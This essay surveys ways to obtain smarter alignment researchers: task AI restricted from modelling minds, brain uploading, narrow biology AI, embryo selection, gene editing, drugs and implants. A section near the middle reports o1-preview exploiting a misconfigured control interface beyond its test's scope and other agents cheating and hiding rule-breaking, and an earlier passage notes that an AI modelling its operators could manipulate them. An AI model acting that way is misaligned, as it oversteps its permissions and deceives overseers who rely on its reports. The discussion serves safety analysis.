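An AI that understood people very well could judge an upload's sanity better than any test on brain tissue, but it could also use that understanding against its operators. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a task AI whose builders prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. Such an AI might still understand materials and machines superbly, but it would be worse at manipulating its programmers, less likely to create conscious beings while predicting people, and somewhat less able to improve itself.

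*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that people's approval of an AI's work is better evidence of its quality when the AI knows little about them. If an AI that knows nothing about engineers designs a city's transit system and the engineers like the plan, they probably like it because it is good. If the AI has an accurate model of what they approve of, it may have fitted the plan to their taste. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, whose marks rise but become a less reliable measure of what the student has learned. They also expect bugs to do less harm in an AI that has little information about people. If a sign error reversed its goal, an AI pursuing the opposite of solving puzzles would be much less frightening than one pursuing the opposite of what humans want.

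Arbital suggests two ways to build such an AI. The first is to have it detect when a problem is becoming one about minds and switch to one of the approved models. This requires a reliable test of whether a program might be a person, which nobody has. The second is to use a system that has known algorithms and doesn't rewrite itself, and to approve each new subject by hand. If such a system sent one request per second to model people in a new way, its supervisors would have 86,400 requests a day to check.

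Even if either method worked, the builders would still face most of the other problems of controlling a task AI. A commenter on the entry doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thought that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has a deep flaw that would probably cause trouble anyway.

The order to scan a brain fits this restriction badly, because a brain is both a material object and a mind. Arbital's uploading example avoids this problem by assuming that the AI can work out a method without simulating a whole brain as a test. The AI is therefore allowed to model two cortical columns but not a whole person, and nobody knows where between the two a model of tissue becomes a model of a mind. The restriction also forbids the AI from running the test most likely to reveal psychosis, so humans would have to run it themselves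 on the first upload. They would then have to keep the AI away from the upload, because it is the kind of detailed model of a human mind that the restriction was meant to deny the AI.

Helping biologists suits a limited AI much better, though not perfectly. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. Data linking genomes to test scores contain much more information about people.

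### Test runs that might suffer

Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer "mind crime". Yudkowsky describes an AI that checks its uploading method by running millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each. If those brains were conscious, the AI would have created millions of people and killed them. This is one reason he wants the AI to check small pieces of tissue instead.

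Those checks would not remove the problem, because someone has to run the first whole brain. It might wake in terror or pain, or be too damaged to report either. If it ran at 10,000 times normal speed and nobody noticed for an hour, more than a year would pass for the upload. The operators could run the first copies slowly, stop at any sign of distress, and store a damaged copy instead of deleting it. They could start with animals, though normal behavior in an emulated mouse would not rule out a disorder of reasoning in an emulated human.

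Consent is also a problem. A volunteer can agree to the scan, but the copy is the one who might suffer, and a damaged copy might be unable to ask anyone to stop. In a drug trial, doctors can recognize when a patient is suffering and the law already protects patients, but there are no equivalent rules for a program that may or may not be a person.

### Whether a safe AI could be strong enough

However well an order is worded, the AI must be able to carry it out. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to threaten anyone is also too weak to stop other projects from building one that destroys the world.

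Yudkowsky argues that if one careful group builds a harmless AI, a less careful group will build a dangerous one soon afterwards. In a dialogue with the researcher Richard Ngo, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2022), he estimates that in the best case AGI would be limited to a very few groups for three months to two years. One of those groups would have to do something decisive in that time. People can't do this without help, because if they could, they could do it now. They therefore need an AI that can work out things they can't.

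Yudkowsky thinks that such an AI's abilities would not stay confined to its task, just as a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively keep it from melting down. He says people must get some systems right on the first attempt, such as one that is smart enough to build molecular machinery and is allowed to. That is a fair description of the AI in Arbital's uploading example. Developers can't make it reliable by trial and error. Yudkowsky notes that a million failed attempts at such machinery would cost too much, and a million failed uploads might injure a million people.

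The argument has less force against the order to help biologists if a moratorium is in place, because an AI that searches for gene variants then doesn't have to stop any rivals. It can also work on one part of the problem at a time, with experiments to check its answers. Alignment research lacks that check, which is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares think, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that an AI would have to be dangerously smart to solve problems that defeat the best alignment researchers.

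In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He said he might allow one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where they start talking or planning. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the halt.

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) sketches how developers might build such an AI. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language, leaving out everything about the papers' authors and the wider world. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts alone. It would learn no programming, psychology or game theory, which MIRI expects would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. The developers would abandon the project at the first warning sign,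 instead of adjusting the AI until the sign went away.

MIRI thinks this might yield cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before the first warning sign, but expects the method to have a limit. Some medical problems are easier for a general intelligence to solve, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine eventually gets smarter at everything. MIRI considers the project extremely dangerous even with the right people in charge, and recommends against trying it.

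Narrow AI therefore looks plausible for parts of the biological work. A program that predicts the shape of a protein, for example, needs no goals of its own. A system that plans a whole research programme, weighs the side effects and picks the next experiment is much closer to a general scientist, but human biologists could do that planning themselves and accept slower progress. The order to develop uploading is harder to divide up, because the AI would have to invent most of the science and then build the machine.

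### What AI does for biology now

Neuroscientists already use narrow AI to map brains. Machine-learning programs trace each neuron's branches through stacks of electron-microscope images, and people correct the mistakes. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex this way and published its results in 2025. These programs do not need to hold a conversation or make plans. They supply part of the wiring diagram that an upload needs, but not the rules for how the connections change.

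Other narrow programs work on DNA, which is closer to what the first order needs. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome, a model that takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts how changing one letter would affect the activity of genes. Its predictions could help biologists work out what a genetic variant does inside a cell, but they would not show how the variant affects a trait such as intelligence, which also depends on how the brain develops and on a person's surroundings.

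### Who gives the orders

Even a perfectly obedient task AI would leave its owners with a great deal of power. Once the fifty uploaded researchers were running, the owners could pause them, copy the most obedient one, or put them all to work on weapons. They could also keep postponing the handover of the decision about a sovereign to the researchers. Biological enhancement would tempt the owners less because its results arrive slowly and other laboratories can repeat them, though the owners could still reserve a good treatment for their friends.

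One commenter on the forum post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* liked the idea of using AGI to run thousands of fast copies of "your best thinkers". The word "your" implies that whoever owns the AI would choose the thinkers. In the post, Critch (2022) argues that a single laboratory should not plan any such act, because rivals would fear it and race to act first, and because the laboratory would have to hire people willing to override other people's property and borders. He would rather have many states and companies each carry out part of a large change.

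Critch's example was a worldwide network that shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this only sounded gentler because it was vague, and asked who would control the network and what would happen to countries that refused. Several institutions could still share control of a task AI, for instance if each had to approve every order. That would make abuse harder, but it would slow the work and would fail if they all wanted the same improper thing.

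MIRI guesses that building a narrow medical AI might not be suicidal, but only if MIRI's own favourite researchers were in charge. It also says that governments shouldn't take its word for this, and that a sensible world would not put such a group in charge.

### Keeping an AI to its task

The plan also assumes that an AI with a limited order will do only what the order allows, but AI agents don't always do so. OpenAI's system card for its o1 models (2024) describes a hacking test in which the program o1-preview was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface for the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a few agents working on a narrow research task also cheated, and some hid that they had broken a rule.

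These agents had limited jobs, and they broke the limits while doing them. So giving an AI a limited task doesn't guarantee that it will limit its methods, and developers would have to build that restraint separately and test it. These were also general agents that could write code and use tools, and a program that only traces neurons has no comparable way to exceed its instructions. The incidents therefore count most heavily against telling an AI to scan and run a brain, which needs an AI at least as capable as these agents and with much wider permissions.

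## What genetic studies show about smarter future children

Biologists can already predict intelligence from DNA, but only roughly. They learned to do this without a task AI, by using association studies, which compare the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. Human genomes differ at millions of places, often by a single chemical letter, and each difference is called a variant. At each place, researchers compare the average test results of people who carry zero, one or two copies of a particular letter.

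*Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single genetic variant typically changes a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which would be 0.15 points for IQ. A polygenic score adds up many such effects. If one variant goes with an extra 0.1 points per copy and another with a loss of 0.05, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.15. Real scores add up effects at thousands or millions of places in the genome. For height, the best-studied example, about 12,000 places each contribute a millimetre or less, but the resulting score has a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres.

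Researchers judge a genetic score by R², the share of the variation in test results that it explains. An R² of 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between the score and the results. People with the same score would still have a standard deviation of 14.2 IQ points, compared with 15 for the whole population.

A score also provides little evidence about causes. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a letter that doesn't affect the brain can predict intelligence because it is usually inherited with a nearby letter that does. This matters a great deal for editing a single letter, since the edit could target the wrong one, but it hardly matters for choosing between embryos, which inherit the whole stretch.

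### Strangers and siblings

If a genetic variant that has no effect on test performance is common in a prosperous region with good schools, people who carry it will do better on tests on average, and an association study may attribute some of that difference to the variant. A similar error can occur when parents pass on variants associated with a love of books and also fill the house with books, because the study may count the effect of the home as an effect of the child's genes. Well-educated people also tend to marry each other, so their children inherit many helpful variants together, and a study may attribute the effects of some variants to another.

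All of this helps a genetic score predict differences between strangers, but not between embryos of the same couple, who would grow up in the same home. Siblings differ genetically because each child randomly inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene. Researchers therefore evaluate a score by checking whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on the intelligence test.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, tested polygenic scores in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales, though fewer had taken the cognitive tests at any one age. Among unrelated people, the correlation between the score and general cognitive ability rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.30 in early adulthood. Within twin pairs, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.15. The correlation for adult height fell much less between the two comparisons,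 from 0.61 among unrelated people to 0.53 within twin pairs.

When Lin and colleagues adjusted for the family's income, education and occupation, the average correlation between the genetic scores and their cognitive and educational measures fell from 0.24 to 0.17 among unrelated people but stayed at 0.13 within sibling pairs. They object to calling the family effects "bias", since these help predict how well a stranger's child will do at school. That is a reasonable defence of the scores as forecasts, but parents choosing an embryo can use only the part of a score that predicts differences between siblings.

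*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay by a geneticist, discusses a puzzling result from UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. Analysts compared genetic variants' effects on the people who carried them with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. For cognitive ability, the correlation between the two sets of effects was −0.59, as if variants that helped a child did harm when a parent had them. The geneticist doesn't believe this is so and suspects confounding that nobody yet understands.

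### How accurate the scores are

The largest published association study of intelligence alone, from 2018, covered about 270,000 people. The polygenic score based on it explains about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence, according to the journal version of *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. In that paper's preprint, Lin and Plomin (2025) combined this score with one for years of education. The combined score explained 12% of the variance in intelligence by early adulthood, and 15% of the variance in a common factor extracted from tests at many ages. These are among the best academic results so far, but they come from comparing people across a white British population, so the scores probably explain less of the difference between siblings.

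A company that sells genetic predictions has reported better results. Its genetic score explained 16.4% of the variance (an R² of 0.164) in a short reasoning test among UK Biobank participants. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the score's effect was 88% as large as among unrelated people, which reduces the R² to about 0.126. The company argued that the test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, was a poor measure of ability. Random errors on a short test add variation that genes don't explain, which makes the genetic effect look smaller. After correcting for this, the company estimated the R² between siblings at about 0.21.

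A peer-reviewed journal published these figures without the method that produced the score. All three reviewers asked for the full algorithm, and one recommended rejection when the company refused. The editors accepted the paper but said that nobody could independently check how much variance the score explained. The company also ran the same sibling tests on a score built from published data and reached similar conclusions about siblings.

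The company's 88% is hard to reconcile with the roughly 50% that Lin and colleagues found for adults. The two estimates come from different tests and different people, and Lin and colleagues had only about a thousand complete pairs for cognitive ability, so their adult estimate is uncertain. Until independent researchers can test the company's score, its results are best read as a claim about what may be possible.

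### What choosing an embryo can add

In embryo selection, the expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score instead of a random one is:

**expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)**

Multiplying 15, the standard deviation of IQ, by √R² gives the spread of predicted IQ across the population. About half the genetic variance lies between siblings, so R² is divided by two. E(n) is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws from a normal curve is likely to be.

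For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If R² is 0.10, the spread among the embryos is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.35 points. The expected gain from choosing the best of the ten is then 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 IQ points.

| Variance explained (R²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

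Choosing from more embryos raises the expected gain surprisingly little. With a predictor whose R² is 0.10, a couple would need more than 100,000 embryos to expect a gain of 15 IQ points.

The calculation assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as the R² suggests. With the adult sibling correlation that Lin and colleagues found, the gain from ten embryos would be about 2.5 points. The company's sibling result gives nearly 6 points, or 7.4 after its correction for the short test. The formula also assumes that the parents are no more genetically alike than a random couple, and that they come from a population similar to the one used to build the score. In the company's data on American children, its score kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample was small.

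The five-point estimate also assumes that all ten embryos could become babies. *PEStimate* (2026), which describes a calculator for the effects of embryo screening, notes that an embryo's score is irrelevant if the embryo is transferred but never born. Many IVF patients don't produce ten viable embryos, so five points is a generous estimate for them even with a good score.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, gave much higher figures, including a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. They assumed a spread of 7.5 points in predicted IQ among a couple's embryos, which corresponds to an R² of 0.50 in the formula. No score that accurate existed then or exists now. Even with these high figures, they expected the effects on society over fifty years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)", with larger effects accumulating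 over generations.

In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points, roughly what the formula gives for five embryos and an R² of 0.04. In most of the large families they studied, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest. They also found that improving the score raises the gain faster than adding embryos does, as the table also shows. The two papers' arithmetic is consistent, but they assume scores of different accuracy.

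Based on a large 2022 study of siblings, the critical geneticist estimates that a score could reach an R² of at most 0.14 between siblings, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to 6 IQ points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, puts the limit at 9 points, based on studies of unrelated people. If the tests behind the lower limit were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, correcting for that would raise it to nearly 8 points. Rare variants, which most association studies miss, might add more.

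Any of these gains would be weak enhancement, because even a couple's best embryo would be one they might have had by luck. Still, if every child gained five points, nearly three times as many would reach an IQ of 145, which could matter a good deal to science. Some companies already sell embryo screening, mainly for disease, though professional societies have warned it isn't ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026).

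### Routes to strong enhancement

Larger gains would require a genome that no couple could expect to get by choosing among their own embryos. Benson-Tilsen measures such a genome by how many standard deviations its polygenic score lies above average. He uses a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ and rounds the correlation down to one third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on that score would then produce a person 3.3 standard deviations above average in intelligence, a gain of about 50 IQ points.

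But that correlation comes from unrelated people. The same genome would add about 23 points with the sibling correlation of 0.15 from Lin and colleagues, or 68 with the company's corrected figure. Even the highest of these is well short of the seven standard deviations, or 105 points, that Benson-Tilsen hopes for, so he would need a better score or an even more extreme genome.

In iterated embryo selection, scientists would pick the embryos with the highest genetic scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would then select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. If each round added 5 IQ points, ten rounds would add 50. But the gains would probably shrink, because there would be fewer good variants left to add, and because repeated reshuffling of the DNA would separate the letters used in the score from the nearby letters that actually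 affect intelligence. Selecting from several couples' embryos would make the good variants run out more slowly.

The EA Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection* traces the idea to Shulman in 2009 and identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main obstacle. Scientists have done this in mice. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs by instead putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and prompting it to discard half its chromosomes. Only about 9% of the fertilised eggs survived to the stage when IVF clinics usually transfer an embryo, and the embryos had chromosomal abnormalities. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method couldn't supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs.

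Benson-Tilsen is interested in a variant called iterated meiotic selection, which would skip the embryos. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. If scientists could trigger it in cells that went on growing in a dish, they could select among the results, fuse the best and repeat. He guesses, very roughly, that once someone has developed the technique, it could reach ten standard deviations of score in a few months for about $100,000.

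**Chromosome selection.** Even the best embryo has some of its parents' worse chromosomes. If scientists could instead build an embryo using each parent's better copy of every chromosome, the child would gain about 18 IQ points, assuming all chromosomes mattered equally and R² were 0.10. That is over three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos. Taking chromosomes from several donors would add more. Biologists can move single chromosomes between cells, but nobody has assembled a healthy human embryo this way.

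**Editing many variants at once.** Tools such as CRISPR can change chosen DNA letters in an embryo or in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. At 0.15 IQ points per change, a gain of 50 points would take more than 330 changes, and a gain of seven standard deviations (105 points) would take 700. These figures assume that every edited variant affects IQ itself. If half of them were only located near the variants that do, the gain would be half as large.

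Visscher and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, modelled how such editing might affect disease. They calculated that changing ten variants could reduce the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, and that changing five could lower "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They did not model intelligence, though they thought people might conceivably use editing to change it greatly one day. Their most dramatic results depend on rare protective variants with large effects, whereas association studies of intelligence have mostly found variants with small effects.

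The method is also a long way off. Visscher and colleagues think it might become possible to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants in about 30 years. Biologists know very few of the causal variants for common diseases, and editing tools sometimes change the wrong letters. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who later went to prison for the work, announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. He was trying to change a single gene to protect them from HIV.

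The *Nature* paper drew immediate criticism. Shai Carmi, who co-wrote the Karavani study, replied in the same journal with Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell that editing embryos to prevent disease was unsafe and unproven. Visscher and colleagues list many of the dangers themselves. The benefit also depends on picking the right letters. In their model of coronary disease, editing the ten letters would reduce the risk about thirtyfold, but only about tenfold if the two most important turned out not to be causes.

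Each of these routes also has to produce a cell that can develop into a healthy child. Chemical marks on DNA help determine which genes are active, and the body resets them when it makes eggs and sperm. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks even if its genome is excellent. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck and suggests that scientists might avoid it by using chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the right marks.

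### Beyond the observed range

The predicted gains assume that effects are additive, meaning that a helpful variant adds as much to a genome that already has thousands of others as it does to an ordinary one. Lin and colleagues found no departures from this for cognitive ability at high or low scores. But a sample of about two thousand people will contain hardly anyone with a score more than three and a half standard deviations above average, and if scores follow the normal curve, nobody has ever had a score ten standard deviations above average.

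Breeding offers some evidence about larger changes. Visscher and colleagues note that selection experiments in other species, like human studies, suggest that genetic variation is mostly additive. Breeders have pushed some traits of crops and livestock far beyond anything in the original population. The critical geneticist finds the comparison baffling, because breeders can control the environment and choose parents from enormous numbers of animals. Still, breeding shows that a trait can keep responding to selection beyond three or four standard deviations. It offers much less reassurance about safety, since breeders accept failures and side effects that no one should accept in children.

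Raising intelligence genetically could also do harm. Variants with large effects tend to be rare, probably because natural selection removes them, and Visscher and colleagues infer that a large change in a trait is likely to be harmful on average. Some combinations of variants might prevent an embryo from developing. Benson-Tilsen also considers the objection that evolution would already have made people smarter if this had no drawbacks. Bostrom and Ord replied that some of the old drawbacks have gone, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

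The same variants affect other traits. In the studies the geneticist cites, variants associated with higher intelligence are also associated with autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and with lower conscientiousness (−0.25), which could matter for the character of the resulting people. Variants associated with longer education are also associated with bipolar disorder. He calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4.

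The evidence from siblings is again mixed. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* (2025) reports that the sibling with the higher polygenic score for autism had slightly higher cognitive ability at 16. The company found no link between its intelligence score and autistic symptoms in American children aged nine and ten, but higher scores went with fewer psychotic-like symptoms and less ADHD. Those children were too young for most cases of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to have appeared.

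A side effect that is minor in embryo selection could be serious in strong enhancement. Suppose that 2% of people have some disorder, and that each standard deviation of the intelligence score raises the underlying tendency to it by a tenth of a standard deviation. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise the risk to about 2.6%. A genome scoring ten standard deviations above average would raise it to about 15%. Scientists could give up some of the gain in intelligence to select against the disorder, but only if they knew about the link.

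### Waiting for the children

Even if one of these methods worked tomorrow, the first children would need two decades or more to become researchers. Einstein, who was unusually quick, was 26 when he published special relativity. If the first strongly enhanced child were born in 2035, that child might be doing original research by about 2060. If the editing technology takes the 30 years that Visscher and colleagues allow for it, the date would be nearer 2080.

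A careful programme would take even longer, because it would produce a few children and watch them for about twenty years for late side effects before producing thousands. If it began in 2035, it would have its large group of researchers around 2080 rather than 2060.

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview suggested enhancing people gradually, with moderately enhanced people working out how to enhance the next group further. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was too slow because most of the easy methods take a generation per step. Another commenter, who had researched enhancement for several years before turning to AI alignment, agreed that changing embryos' genes could do a great deal over several generations but doubted there was time for even one.

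Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably time, and that delaying AI is useful only if people have a way out to work towards in the meantime. His answer makes more sense under a moratorium. Anyone who wants enhanced researchers sooner would have to change the brains of adults.

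## What trials in living adults show

A treatment that worked on adults could help researchers who already understand the alignment problem, without waiting for children to grow up. This matters most if a moratorium is short. But adults might need time too. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview guesses that an adult who suddenly became two standard deviations smarter would still need about ten years to master a new field.

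Scientists have tried many ways of improving adult thinking. They usually report the average difference between treated and untreated people in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 would be 3 points on an IQ scale, though most trials use short laboratory tasks instead of IQ tests.

### Drugs

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy, rested adults, most of them in their twenties. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug for ADHD, improved it by 0.21 overall and by about 0.4 on tests of recall and sustained attention. D-amphetamine had no detectable effect. The analysis excluded another 22 papers that didn't report the necessary statistics, so the true averages could be somewhat different.

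Most of these tasks are much simpler than research. *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (Battleday and Brem, 2015) suggests that modafinil helped more consistently on complex tests, though a few studies found it made creative thinking worse.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), a trial published in *Science Advances*, then tested all three drugs on a hard problem. Forty people had to choose, from items of different weights and values, the most valuable selection that a knapsack could hold. Each person took each drug and a placebo, at least a week apart, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which one was being taken.

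The participants worked harder on the drugs but did no better. They found the best selection about half the time with or without them, and the average value of their selections fell slightly on the drugs. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Each move also improved the selection less, apparently because they were trying items more randomly.

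People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to make worse than average moves on the drugs, and vice versa. This counts against the enhancement-first plan, which would give the drugs to very able people. But the trial was small, and the effects of one dose of an unfamiliar drug may differ from those of taking it for months.

Much of the benefit may come from increased motivation. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) describes research in which methylphenidate made students find mathematical exercises more interesting. That could help a bored researcher, but probably not one who is already interested but stuck. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

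### Brain stimulation and training

In transcranial direct current stimulation, a weak current passes through the skull and makes the neurons beneath slightly more excitable. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013), in which adults learned an unfamiliar set of number symbols while receiving the current. Stimulating one part of the brain helped them learn the symbols but made them use the symbols less automatically. Stimulating another part had the opposite effect.

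Even this mixed result may be too optimistic. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no significant effect in any of 59 analyses. Other researchers objected to how Horvath's team combined the studies, and repeated sessions might work better. Still, a large and reliable gain in intelligence would probably have shown up in the analyses.

Cognitive training has a different problem: people get much better at the exercises, but the improvement rarely transfers to anything else. In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that adults who practised the dual n-back, a difficult memory game, also improved on a test of reasoning. Players follow a series of positions and a series of letters, and respond when either matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Redick and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with a second group who practised a different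 task, so that both groups expected to improve, and found that the memory game did not improve reasoning.

In the largest test, 11,430 people practised cognitive tasks online for six weeks. They improved on every task they had practised, but not on other tests, even closely related ones (Owen et al., 2010). This effect of practice also makes enhancement hard to measure, because someone who takes the same IQ test repeatedly will score higher without becoming smarter.

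### Schooling

The clearest gains come from ordinary schooling. Researchers cannot ethically keep children out of school for an experiment, so they study policy changes that gave some children more schooling than others. Norwegian municipalities lengthened compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times between 1955 and 1972. Brinch and Galloway (2012) compared young men's scores on the army's intelligence test and estimated that each extra year of schooling had added 3.7 IQ points.

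Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They found gains of 1 to 5 IQ points per year of school, depending on the method. In studies of policy changes like Norway's, the gain was about 2 points. The highest estimate came from comparing children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school.

It isn't clear that school makes people better at thinking in general. Ritchie and colleagues (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took more tests at about 70. Those with more schooling did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern suggested improvement in particular skills, not in the general ability behind all the tests. The extra years in the policy studies went mostly to teenagers who would otherwise have left school, so those studies are weak evidence of what another year of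 study would do for someone who already has a doctorate.

### What implants can do

A brain-computer implant can read from the brain, write to it, or do both. It reads by recording the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and a program learns which patterns occur when the patient tries to move a hand or say a word. It writes by passing small currents that make neurons fire.

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Paralysed patients use it to move a cursor, type and play games. At the University of California, Davis, a man whose speech had become unintelligible because of the disease ALS received 256 electrodes. In 2024 his doctors reported that a computer displayed the words he was trying to say with about 97% accuracy, and in 2025 that it could speak for him almost without delay. Devices that send signals into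 the nervous system are less advanced. In a 2025 trial, 38 people who had lost their central vision received a light-sensitive chip under the retina. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read noticeably more of an eye chart than before.

These are wonderful results for the patients, but they aren't evidence that implants can make anyone smarter. The man with ALS already knew what he wanted to say, and the implant bypassed the damage so he could say it. A healthy person can already talk and type, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that it is hard for an implant to beat keyboards, mice and steering wheels.

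The trials closest to enhancement have tested memory. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) studied 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A program stimulated the brain when its activity suggested that the patient would forget a word, and recall rose by about 15%. But many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the stimulation may have made up for a deficit. Remembering a list of words is also very different from solving a new problem.

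Benson-Tilsen suggests using implants to add connections within a brain. About half the human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that carry signals between regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. He thinks this suggests that long-distance communication is important for intelligence, and that wires might carry the signals faster. He guesses that a large effect would need more than a million connections, but existing implants provide fewer than 10,000. A million would take nearly a thousand Neuralink devices, which have 1,024 electrodes each, and electrodes tend to kill the neurons around them. Connecting two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, but he isn't sure it would make the pair much better at hard problems than talking does.

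### Editing genes in adult brains

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman, is the most ambitious proposal for adults. They suggest using base editors and prime editors to change hundreds or thousands of the genetic variants that association studies have linked to intelligence. These newer relatives of CRISPR make fewer dangerous mistakes because they can change DNA letters without cutting both strands.

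They would first have to get the editor into most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. An injection into the brain would mainly reach cells near the needle, so they would prefer to inject tiny bubbles of fat into a vein, each carrying instructions for making the editor, much as some COVID vaccines carry instructions for making a viral protein. But the liver absorbs most of these bubbles, and the blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed layer of cells, keeps out most of the rest. Viruses can also carry an editor, but the immune system learns to attack them, which makes a second dose difficult. A laboratory manager who commented on the post thought choosing and making the edits was relatively easy, and delivering the editor in a living body was the hard part.

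The edits would also have to affect intelligence when made in an adult. Association studies compare people who have had different variants since conception, and some of those variants probably affect intelligence by changing how the brain grows. For example, the gene DCX, which is active in young neurons, is about 80 times less active at age 27 than at its peak before birth, so editing it in an adult would probably do little. Other genes, including groups involved in synapses, remain active throughout life, and GeneSmith and kman report that about 84% of all genes are active somewhere in the adult brain. They assume that an edit would have, on average, half as much effect in an adult as in an embryo, but nobody has tested this.

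They also assume that half the attempted edits succeed, that editors can reach 90% of the variants, that 98% of variants are in places safe to edit, and that errors cost 5% of the benefit. Together these give:

**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21**

With the genetic data they had, ideal edits in an embryo would have added about 30 IQ points, so the adult gain would have been about 6. With data on three million people, they calculated that 2,500 edits might add more than 100 points. That figure depends heavily on the untested assumption. A reader who reviewed the post thought perhaps only 1–20% of the effect would remain after childhood. If so, 100 points would shrink to between 2 and 40.

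Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit for adults at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This could still be strong enhancement for someone already exceptional, since 45 points would take a person from 160 to 205.

In 2025, doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a base editor made for his own rare mutation and delivered to his liver in lipid nanoparticles (tiny fat bubbles). He received three doses, which is encouraging for a plan that needs many. GeneSmith and kman had hoped that a trial of VERVE-101, a treatment for high cholesterol, would prove the method. The drug's developer stopped enrolling patients in 2024 after a safety problem that it blamed on the nanoparticles, and moved to a version that uses different ones.

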